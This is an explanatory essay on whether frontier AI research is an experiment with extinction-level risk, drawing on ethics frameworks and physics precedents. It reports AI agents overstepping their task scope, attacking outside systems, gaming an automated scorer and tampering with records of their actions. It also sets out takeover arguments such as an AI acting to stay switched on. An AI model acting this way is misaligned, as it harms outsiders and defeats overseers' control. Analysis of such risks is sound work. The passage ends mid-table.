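# When research toward superhuman AI counts as an experiment with extinction-level risk

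## What research toward superhuman AI is, and why extinction comes into it

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research and strategy. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Some of their leaders also think AI could kill everyone. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.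 Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The companies continued their work. If the signatories are right about the danger, that work starts to resemble an experiment that includes all of humanity, mostly without people's knowledge. Whether that description is accurate depends a good deal on the kind of AI, research and disaster being considered.

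Definitions of superhuman AI are broadly similar but differ in how much they require. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has warned about the technology for many years, has a stricter definition, under which the system must substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Neither definition covers a program like AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player in three days but could do nothing else.

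US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used a much wider definition when they proposed a ban in September 2026. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might already cover systems on the market. The bill also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other skills. Nobody could tell whether a system meets this part of the definition without first settling how dangerous it is.

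### The stages of frontier research

Frontier research is work that aims to create AI more capable than any that exists. A hospital that adapts an existing model to read X-rays is doing a kind of AI research, but not frontier research. Frontier research has roughly six stages.

1. Theory. Researchers work out new methods on paper, or study how a model's ability grows with more data and computing power. No new system comes out of this stage.
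2. Small trials. They train small, cheap models to see whether an idea works before they spend heavily on it.
3. The full training run. This is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. Reinforcement learning follows: the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.
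4. Testing. Staff and outside evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, manipulating people or operating without supervision.
5. Internal use. The developer's own employees put the model to work, often on further AI research.
6. Release. Customers get access to the model, or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download.

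In practice, the stages overlap. Engineers test a model while it is still in training, and staff may use an early version while colleagues prepare the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses a coarser division into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. During research, the company tries to keep models inside sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Once employees use a model, the company focuses on monitoring its behaviour, and after release it also focuses on preventing customers from misusing it.

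When someone says that "AI research" endangers humanity, it matters which stage of research they mean. Theoretical work produces ideas, which other people may later use in dangerous ways. A full training run produces a capable system. Developers don't write the system's abilities by hand, so they can learn what it can do only by examining it during or after the run.

Two companies now treat the training run itself as a decision point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well it pursues the goals people want it to pursue) and the security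 of its weights. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay (announcement reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that testing an AI model can itself be dangerous. Testers have to use a model to test it, so some internal use always comes before the results are in. If a model were dangerously good at manipulation, its first potential victims would be the people testing it for that ability.

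### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all humans. Global catastrophe is a broader and vaguer term. Since 2022, the U.S. Code has defined "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction but narrower than global catastrophe, and includes both extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects short of extinction.

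*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that helps distinguish global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills 100%. With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors. If their descendants rebuild, the war was a global catastrophe, the worst in history, but not an existential one. If they live on at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, the war was an existential catastrophe, even though humanity survived. Only the 100% war is extinction. Parfit thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history. He believed that most people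 see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war.

An existential catastrophe can happen without mass death. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Such cases are harder to identify than extinction. Greaves observes that someone living just after the takeover could not be certain it was permanent, and that if the regime fell after forty years, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe in the strict sense.

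Sources define these terms differently, which can mislead readers. American law defines "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction only, so Greaves's dictatorship falls outside it. Philosophers sometimes use terms more broadly than ordinary speech does. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Greaves argues that the replacement of our species by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and capacity for experience that made humans matter. On such a definition, every living person could die without an existential catastrophe. The plain sense of extinction is the relevant one for people asking what an experiment might do to them. Häggström has some sympathy for arguments about the value of the far future, but has come to regard them as an impractical detour in this debate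 because the threat is to everyone now alive.

An act carries an extinction-level risk if there is a chance, not shown to be negligible, that it leads to the death of all humans. Häggström remarks that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so a definition that included negligible chances would be too broad to be useful. An act whose odds nobody knows still counts, because its risk has not been shown to be negligible.

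### Why anyone expects AI to be capable of this

Häggström sets out the case in two claims, one about what AI could do and one about what it would be inclined to do.

The claim about capabilities is that people can build a machine vastly superior to humans in the mental abilities relevant to taking over the world, and can do so in the not-too-distant future. The argument that this is possible assumes that evolution, an imperfect process, is unlikely to have given us the highest attainable intelligence, and that thinking is a form of information processing, which does not require a brain made of living cells. Häggström grants that the timing is more open to debate. Those who expect such a machine soon point to the steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and to the prospect that AI will take over AI research and speed up its own improvement. The machine would not need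 a robot body to affect the physical world, because it could act through the internet, or persuade and pay people to act for it.

The claim about motivations is that unless people make sure a superhuman AI's goals are highly aligned with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Two ideas from the older literature support this. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system of any level of intelligence could have practically any final goal, however pointless it looks to us. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, staying switched on and acquiring more resources would help an AI whether its goal was to make paperclips or model the climate. Häggström also cites a growing body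 of experiments and incidents in which existing AI systems behaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

The argument needs both claims, because owners could switch off an AI with alien goals but modest abilities, and an immensely capable AI that shared human goals would have no reason to turn on people. Developers who keep building more capable AI without solving alignment risk creating a system with both the ability and a reason to take control from humanity. People would then stand in its way or occupy resources it could use, and the conflict might end in their extinction.

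Häggström concludes only that this could happen. MIRI holds that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports estimates from prominent figures that fall between these positions. Häggström's weaker conclusion is enough for research to carry an extinction-level risk, if nobody can show that the chance is negligible.

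Writers also describe two routes that do not depend on an AI turning against people. One is misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The other is a gradual loss of human influence. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, has compared this to climate change, describing a series of incremental harms that wear away human institutions and agency.

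### Classifying research and permitting it

Classing research as an experiment with extinction-level risk describes what it might cause and how much anyone knows about the odds. Whether anyone may carry it out is a separate question that requires moral judgment and more facts, such as what the research would achieve, what would happen if nobody did it, and whether the people at risk have had any say.

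Whether an experiment carries extinction-level risk does not settle whether it should go ahead. In a hypothetical case, astronomers discover a comet that has an even chance of striking the Earth and killing everyone. Engineers have an untested device that would push the comet clear, except for a one in a hundred chance that it steers the comet into the Earth instead. Launching the device is an experiment with extinction-level risk by any reasonable standard, but nearly everyone would want it launched because doing nothing is fifty times as dangerous. Conversely, a developer may have excellent reasons to withhold a model that threatens nobody's survival, for instance because it is very good at fraud.

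Häggström concludes that the companies' conduct is "morally impermissible", but this conclusion also depends on further premises about how much risk is tolerable, consent, and the weakness of present safety tests. A reader could accept both claims about AI and still reject the conclusion by disputing one of those premises.

People inside the industry divide in the same way. Amodei signed the 2023 statement, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still describes AI's risks as serious but rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can make the risks very small. By contrast, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, supports the ban. In a statement quoted by Cappelletti (2026),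 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Scholz said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes a more conditional position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race ahead regardless, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China. This would be because a negotiated slowdown was no longer the alternative, even though the research would be no safer.

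### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long sequences of actions with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The essay also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm, no better aligned, would have done. Senior people at the laboratories now state the danger bluntly. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger,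 who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and reports his view that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who has just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and thinks that most people could then die.

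## What makes developing a technology an experiment

The idea that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society comes from engineering ethics. The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger proposed it in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. Their main reason was that a new technology's effects on society are usually hard to predict. In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar argument about what they called real-world experiments, focusing on unpredictable risks. Other researchers have since applied the idea to nuclear power, genetically modified crops and sunscreens that contain nanoparticles. In 2007 a European expert group warned of serious ethical problems if citizens were routinely becoming subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

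In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it in use to judge its social benefits and risks straightforwardly. Simulations and laboratory tests help, but large uncertainties often remain until the technology is in use. By this definition, introducing Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer display, was experimental, while building another bridge of a known design is not.

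There is no sharp line between experimental and established technologies, and a single technology can be experimental in some respects but not in others. Van de Poel points out that people have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, so in some respects nuclear energy is no longer experimental. But fifty years is very little experience with storing nuclear waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, companies have operated chatbots for long enough to know a good deal about their errors and how people use them, but nobody has operated a superhuman AI. Experience with weaker systems may not carry over, because the feared danger comes from abilities they lack.

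Superhuman AI would be an experimental technology under this definition, but being experimental is not enough to create an extinction-level risk. Google Glass was experimental too, and nobody had reason to think it might cause human extinction. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a post about the framework on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, treats uncertainty and the potential for major social change as separate properties. Its main example is the iPhone, which had both when Apple launched it in 2007. The post notes that society would have insisted on a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug but asked for nothing similar from Apple.

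The claim that a technology could cause extinction also needs a separate argument. Without experience of the technology, nobody can cite a track record to show that the chance of disaster is negligible, but that lack of experience is not itself a reason to think disaster is possible. For AI, that reason has to come from arguments like Häggström's.

### The control dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem, now known as the control dilemma, that affects most new technologies. Early on, developers can change a technology easily but don't know what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on the technology so heavily that it is hard to change.

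One response is anticipation, where developers try to predict the effects early and design the technology accordingly. The other is incrementalism, where they introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and correct mistakes. Van de Poel favours incrementalism, drawing on Karl Popper's case for piecemeal social reform and the political scientist Charles Lindblom's work on trial and error. He thinks anticipation is worthwhile but will always miss some effects.

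He also warns that anticipation can fix people's attention on scenarios that are "morally thrilling but very unlikely". His example is grey goo, in which tiny self-copying robots escape control and consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who developed the scenario, later conceded that it was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

A sceptic could make the same complaint about extinction from AI, that a dramatic scenario may crowd out more probable harms. One difference is that Drexler played down grey goo, whereas the heads of three leading AI companies have signed a public warning about extinction. However, their signatures don't establish how likely extinction is or answer the complaint. Whether van de Poel's warning applies to AI depends on that probability, which his framework provides no way to estimate.

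Incrementalism works only if early mistakes are small enough for people to survive and learn from. Developers can release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learn a lot from how the early ones fail. But if AI at some level of ability could take control from humanity, experience with less capable models would not be a safe trial of those that reach that level. Correcting a mistake late might also be harder than usual. An entrenched technology is hard to change because people rely on it, and a superhuman AI with goals of its own might also act to prevent the change.

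### Safety conditions at each stage

Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for experimenting responsibly with a new technology. He began with three codes for research on human subjects: the Helsinki Declaration, the American Common Rule and the Nuremberg Code, which was written in response to Nazi experiments. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly), then adapted the results to technology. Eight of the conditions concern safety, and others concern matters such as democratic approval and the fair distribution of hazards.

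Van de Poel's conditions help people judge whether an experiment is acceptable, not whether something counts as one. He describes them as obligations that hold unless stronger moral reasons override them. He wrote them for the introduction of technology into society, so applying them to a training run or to internal use stretches them somewhat. This is still useful because it shows where a developer's control over the risk depends on something that could fail.

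| Safety condition | Full training run | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust other reasonable ways of learning first | Small trials help, but some abilities may appear only in the full model | Tests can come first, but testers already have to use the model | Tests and internal use can come first |
| Monitor data and risks | The developer can keep records, but far more than people can read | The same, with more varied activity to check | The developer can watch its own service, but not copies that other people run |
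| Be able and willing to adapt or stop | The developer can end the run | The developer can withdraw the model if it notices a problem in time | The developer can close its service, but nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| Contain the risks | Easiest here, if the model has no route to outside systems | Harder, because useful work often requires access to real code and networks | The developer mostly gives up containment and relies on limits to misuse |
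| Scale up gradually | Developers can train larger models in steps, but a step may bring unexpected abilities | Developers can widen access and permissions in steps | Developers can admit customers in steps |
| Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Money already spent makes a run harder to abandon | The company may come to depend on the model for its research | Whole industries may come to depend on the model |
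| Avoid undermining resilience | Little direct effect on society | Staff may lose the ability to check or replace the model's work | Society may lose skills and fallback systems |
| Keep harm reversible, or compensate for it | The developer can delete the model if no copy has left its computers | The developer can undo changes that it knows about | Wider effects may be impossible to undo |

Training looks like the safest of these stages, but mainly because of containment. A developer can stop a run, delete the model and start again only while the model and its effects are confined to the developer's own computers. If the model gets out or affects outside systems, stopping the run may achieve little.

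Van de Poel asks for containment only as far as is reasonably possible. The Nuremberg Code is stricter about experiments that could cause death or disabling injury, but he relaxed this because developers usually can't rule out all harm from an experimental technology. His condition is sensible for a smartphone, but the developer of a system that might kill everyone could meet it and still put the whole world at risk. His condition on reversibility has a similar gap, because it allows compensation when harm is irreversible, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

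Other writers are stricter. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) summarises an argument by Jan Bergen, who studied the burial of nuclear waste, that an experiment is responsible only if people can both stop it and undo its consequences. It also describes additional conditions that Wolter Pieters and colleagues propose for technologies that face deliberate attack. Such conditions would matter for AI even during training, because if a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would lose control of it even if the model had not misbehaved.

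There has been one attempt to turn the sixteen conditions into procedures for AI, though for a use with much lower stakes. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers first explore the likely effects of a teaching tool, then test prototypes in controlled settings, and only then run field experiments. The paper divides tools into six levels of automation. It recommends gradual testing for the lower three and would require it for the upper three, where teachers start to hand over oversight to the software. Van de Poel is one of the paper's four authors.

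Under this approach, scrutiny depends on how much the system does unsupervised. The same principle could apply to frontier research, and release would then not always count as the most important step. A company may give an unreleased research agent far more freedom than it gives a chatbot it sells to the public.

### The objection that nobody stands outside

Peter Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that introducing a technology into society is an experiment in the scientific sense. In both the natural and social sciences, the experimenter stands outside the system under study, chooses the set-up, controls the conditions, and decides when to start and stop. Only the outcome is beyond the experimenter's control, since the experiment would have little point otherwise.

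New technologies often become part of larger systems that also include people and institutions. Kroes gives the examples of electricity supply and public transport, which depend on laws, billing systems and human operators as well as hardware. Operators may go on strike, or depart from a protocol because they think following it would be wrong. Other people inside the system try to redesign parts of it. The whole system may also behave in ways that nobody can control by controlling its parts, and some researchers regard large blackouts as an example. An experimenter could not stand outside such a system and run it.

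Kroes adds that stopping an experiment does not necessarily restore the original system. Someone who loads a beam until it buckles, for example, is left with a buckled beam. Kroes also points out that unexpected behaviour can make an experiment impossible to stop. Researchers were able to end the Stanford prison experiment early for moral reasons because they still controlled it, whereas the operators lost control of the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

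This weakens the case for calling the release of an AI model an experiment. Once millions of people use a model and the developer keeps altering it in response to what they do, the release has little in common with a controlled trial. Kroes suggests that "design experiment" may fit better, since the developers keep revising what they are testing. But he is not sure that this is an experiment either, because frequent revisions make it unclear what anyone has learned. He concludes that people should be careful about applying rules from scientific research, such as informed consent.

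Kroes's objection offers no reassurance about survival, though. An experiment with someone in control, fixed conditions and a reliable way to stop is safer than an undertaking with none of these, so someone who accepts his argument should conclude that releasing a superhuman AI would be less controlled than an experiment. People exposed to the risk have little reason to care whether the company meets a scientist's definition of an experimenter, or whether it wants to learn anything. They are exposed because someone is acting without knowing the outcome, and that outcome could harm them.

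However, the lack of an outside controller is not a sign of extreme danger, since electricity grids and railways also lack one and nobody expects them to end humanity. The Chernobyl point is more relevant to AI because a capable AI, unlike the reactor, might have goals that give it a reason to interfere with the controls.

Kroes's objection also has much less force against a training run. The developer builds the system, sets the conditions, stays outside it and can end the run. A training run in a well-sealed computing environment is close to an ordinary laboratory experiment, but it is also an experiment on outsiders if the seal fails.

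### When laboratory work reaches outsiders

In van de Poel's account, a social experiment begins when a technology enters society, which for an AI model would normally mean its release. Several incidents in 2026 show that this starting point can be too late.

The largest was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 8 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems,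 did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The people who built the test had, by oversight, given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents began looking for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and took part anyway.

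None of this required a release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of it was an internal research prototype that the company had no plans to release. Isolation had apparently failed even earlier. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The investigators focused on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these agents were often unreliable.

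Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but that boundary was missing because a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

The models' mistaken belief may not fully explain what they did. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The company also took until August to identify one of the incidents, which happened in January, because a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar severity.

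In a separate test of Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model failed to stay within its task, but the incident provides little evidence of how well a barrier would have worked.

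More routine work also affected outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around limits on what it could access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents.

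One incident shows how little capability an AI needs to affect a stranger. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them in October. The message was marked as spam in the site's records and had never reached investigators. Anthropic has since cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

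Containment does not always fail. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it checked recent internal evaluations of its pre-release models and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had taken advantage of misconfigured sandboxes, but without compromising any outside system. But METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

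The delays may matter as much as the breaches, because experimenters can't stop an experiment for causing harm until they notice the harm. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the Philadelphia police didn't hear about the false tip for nearly twelve weeks, delays that would have given a dangerous system plenty of time to act.

Laboratory work becomes an experiment on outsiders when the system can affect them and the developer can't reliably prevent it. This can happen well before release. Theoretical work doesn't qualify, because it produces no system that could act. Pretraining alone usually doesn't either, because the model only predicts text and nothing carries out its output, although the weights could still be stolen. Once the developer lets the model use tools, as often happens in reinforcement learning, testing and internal use, whether the work qualifies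 depends on what the model can reach, what it can do, and how good the barriers are.

An experiment on outsiders does not necessarily threaten everyone's survival, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to doing so. In the four security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given, never tried to coordinate with other agents and never concealed evidence. The OpenAI agents, which were trying to get a passing score, did coordinate, and some tried to tamper with records of their actions, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. To cause extinction, an AI would also need to keep operating despite people's efforts to stop it and have a means of killing everyone. The incidents provide no evidence that current models could do either, but they do show that a developer cannot dismiss the risk from a more capable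 model just because the model is still in the laboratory.

People who have studied the Hugging Face attack closely still find it alarming. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. The way the attack ended is not very reassuring either, because it wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

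## Earlier experiments suspected of endangering everyone

Scientists have asked before whether an experiment might destroy the world. The best-documented cases come from physics, where researchers could describe the feared chain of events and calculate whether it was possible. Biologists have had much weaker theory, and have sometimes paused their work in response.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Some physicists had feared that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make the neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could burn through the whole atmosphere.

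In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the journalist Horgan reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study it in more detail. By the time of the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. Bethe said his own worry that day was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would fail.

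Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in an August 1946 report, a year after Trinity, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei would react whenever they collided. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far bigger than any then under consideration could make enough air that hot. Even then, the hot electrons would pass so much energy to light that the reaction would die out.

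"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nitrogen fusion reaction to spread through the air. It left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ruled out a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. They found that the oceans would burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and were ignited by a 20-million-megaton bomb.

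Compton seems to have remembered the matter differently. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to go ahead because German scientists might be building a bomb for Hitler.

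The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the number hard to understand because the 1946 report contains no estimate of probability and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier said that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton, but Kent doubts this because Compton apparently never tried to correct the article. The number has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

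Compton's figure is therefore nearly useless as an estimate of the danger, but it is more useful as evidence about the decision. If Buck's account is right, a senior scientist decided what chance of ending human life was tolerable, and the public read about it fourteen years later. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected to such reasoning in 1946, before the United States tested a bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe looked very weak.

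### Castle Bravo

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected it to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and caused many deaths, although the exact number is disputed.

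Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about the lithium reaction rather than the nitrogen calculation. He worries that superhuman AI could discover dangerous possibilities in nature much faster than people have.

Bravo's designers, however, assumed that an uncertain reaction would not happen, while Konopinski's group assumed that one would happen as often as possible. An error like Bravo's would therefore have done little damage to the group's argument. A developer who assumes that a model lacks a dangerous ability because no test has revealed it reasons more like Bravo's designers.

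### The colliders and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Critics feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a tiny particle of "strange matter". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a worst case in which the strangelet would absorb all the normal matter it touched, growing inside the Earth for many years until it consumed the planet. The alarm may have begun with a comment in *Scientific American* by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who compared strangelets to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that Wilczek concluded a disaster was "not plausible".

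Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), the revised version of their report, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and it would have to be negatively charged, because a positive one would repel other nuclei. Theory counted against each condition. The committee compared making something as cold as a strangelet in so hot a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace.

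The committee also looked for evidence that nature had already run the experiment. The argument goes like this:

1. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. Some are heavy nuclei with as much energy as those in a collider.
2. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its surface contains iron. Over five billion years, iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times (a 1 followed by 28 zeros) at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator.
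3. A strangelet made this way would be moving fast and would usually break up before it came to rest. To allow for that, the committee counted only one collision in a million, which leaves 10²².
4. The Moon is still there. The chance that one such collision starts a disaster is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in 10²².
5. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Multiplying the two numbers gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the whole experiment, or 1 in 50 billion.

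The answer depends heavily on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and its collisions are more energetic than those in step 2. When the committee counted only collisions of gold-like nuclei at RHIC's full energy, the Moon's survival gave no useful limit.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found another gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest and survive. On the Moon, cosmic rays hit stationary nuclei, so a strangelet produced in the same way would fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up. If collisions produced strangelets only in this way, the Moon's survival would not rule out this danger at RHIC. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide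 with each other in space. Some of those collisions are also nearly head-on, and slow strangelets from them would collect in the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. The observed number of supernovae limits how often this can happen.

| Group | Evidence | Upper bound on disaster over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion |
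| Jaffe and colleagues | Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 |
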